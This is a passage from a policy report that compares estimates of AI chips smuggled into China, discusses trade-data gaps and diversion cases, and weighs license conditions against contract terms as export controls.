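Some buyers arrange their own smuggling, so Epoch AI adjusted the figure upward. Its final median estimates for the whole period were 530,000 H100 equivalents based on the allegations and 700,000 based on the market.

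Epoch AI took much of the market method from Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. They found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces (CNAS 2025). The sellers' claims implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though Grunewald and Fist called this data patchy and probably unreliable. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk then extended the CNAS estimate into 2025.

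| Estimate | Period | Median | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 chips |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100 equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100 equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The estimates agree fairly well, but this isn't as reassuring as it looks, because they share many of the same assumptions and news reports.

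Trade records provide a more independent clue. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, but so could differences in how the two countries classify goods or record their origin. C4ADS found 50 individual shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. It says this count almost certainly understates the problem.

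The alleged diversion cases don't show whether contracts or public controls failed. In the Super Micro case, the alleged scheme got past the manufacturer's compliance staff, the end-user documents and a Commerce Department inspector. Sales to much of Southeast Asia didn't need a license at the time, so in many of the alleged cases there were probably no license conditions to break. Supporters of public conditions can argue that chips get diverted when the government relies on contracts instead. Skeptics can reply that US law already prohibited sending the chips on to China, and that this didn't prevent the alleged shipments either.

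To compare the two, researchers would need to know how many chips went to buyers with license conditions, buyers with strong contracts and buyers with neither, and what share of each group's chips went missing. They would also have to account for closer checks finding more missing chips, which can make the better system look worse. The smuggling estimates leave out remote rentals and sales that the government allowed. By May 2026, BIS had approved more chips for China than Epoch AI's median estimate of all chips smuggled through 2025, although few of the approved chips have gone into service.

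The next year is unlikely to show whether public conditions work better than private contract terms. BIS's license requirement for Malaysia and Nvidia's tracking requirement came only 11 days apart, so if fewer chips disappear from Johor in 2027, it will be hard to tell which requirement caused the drop.
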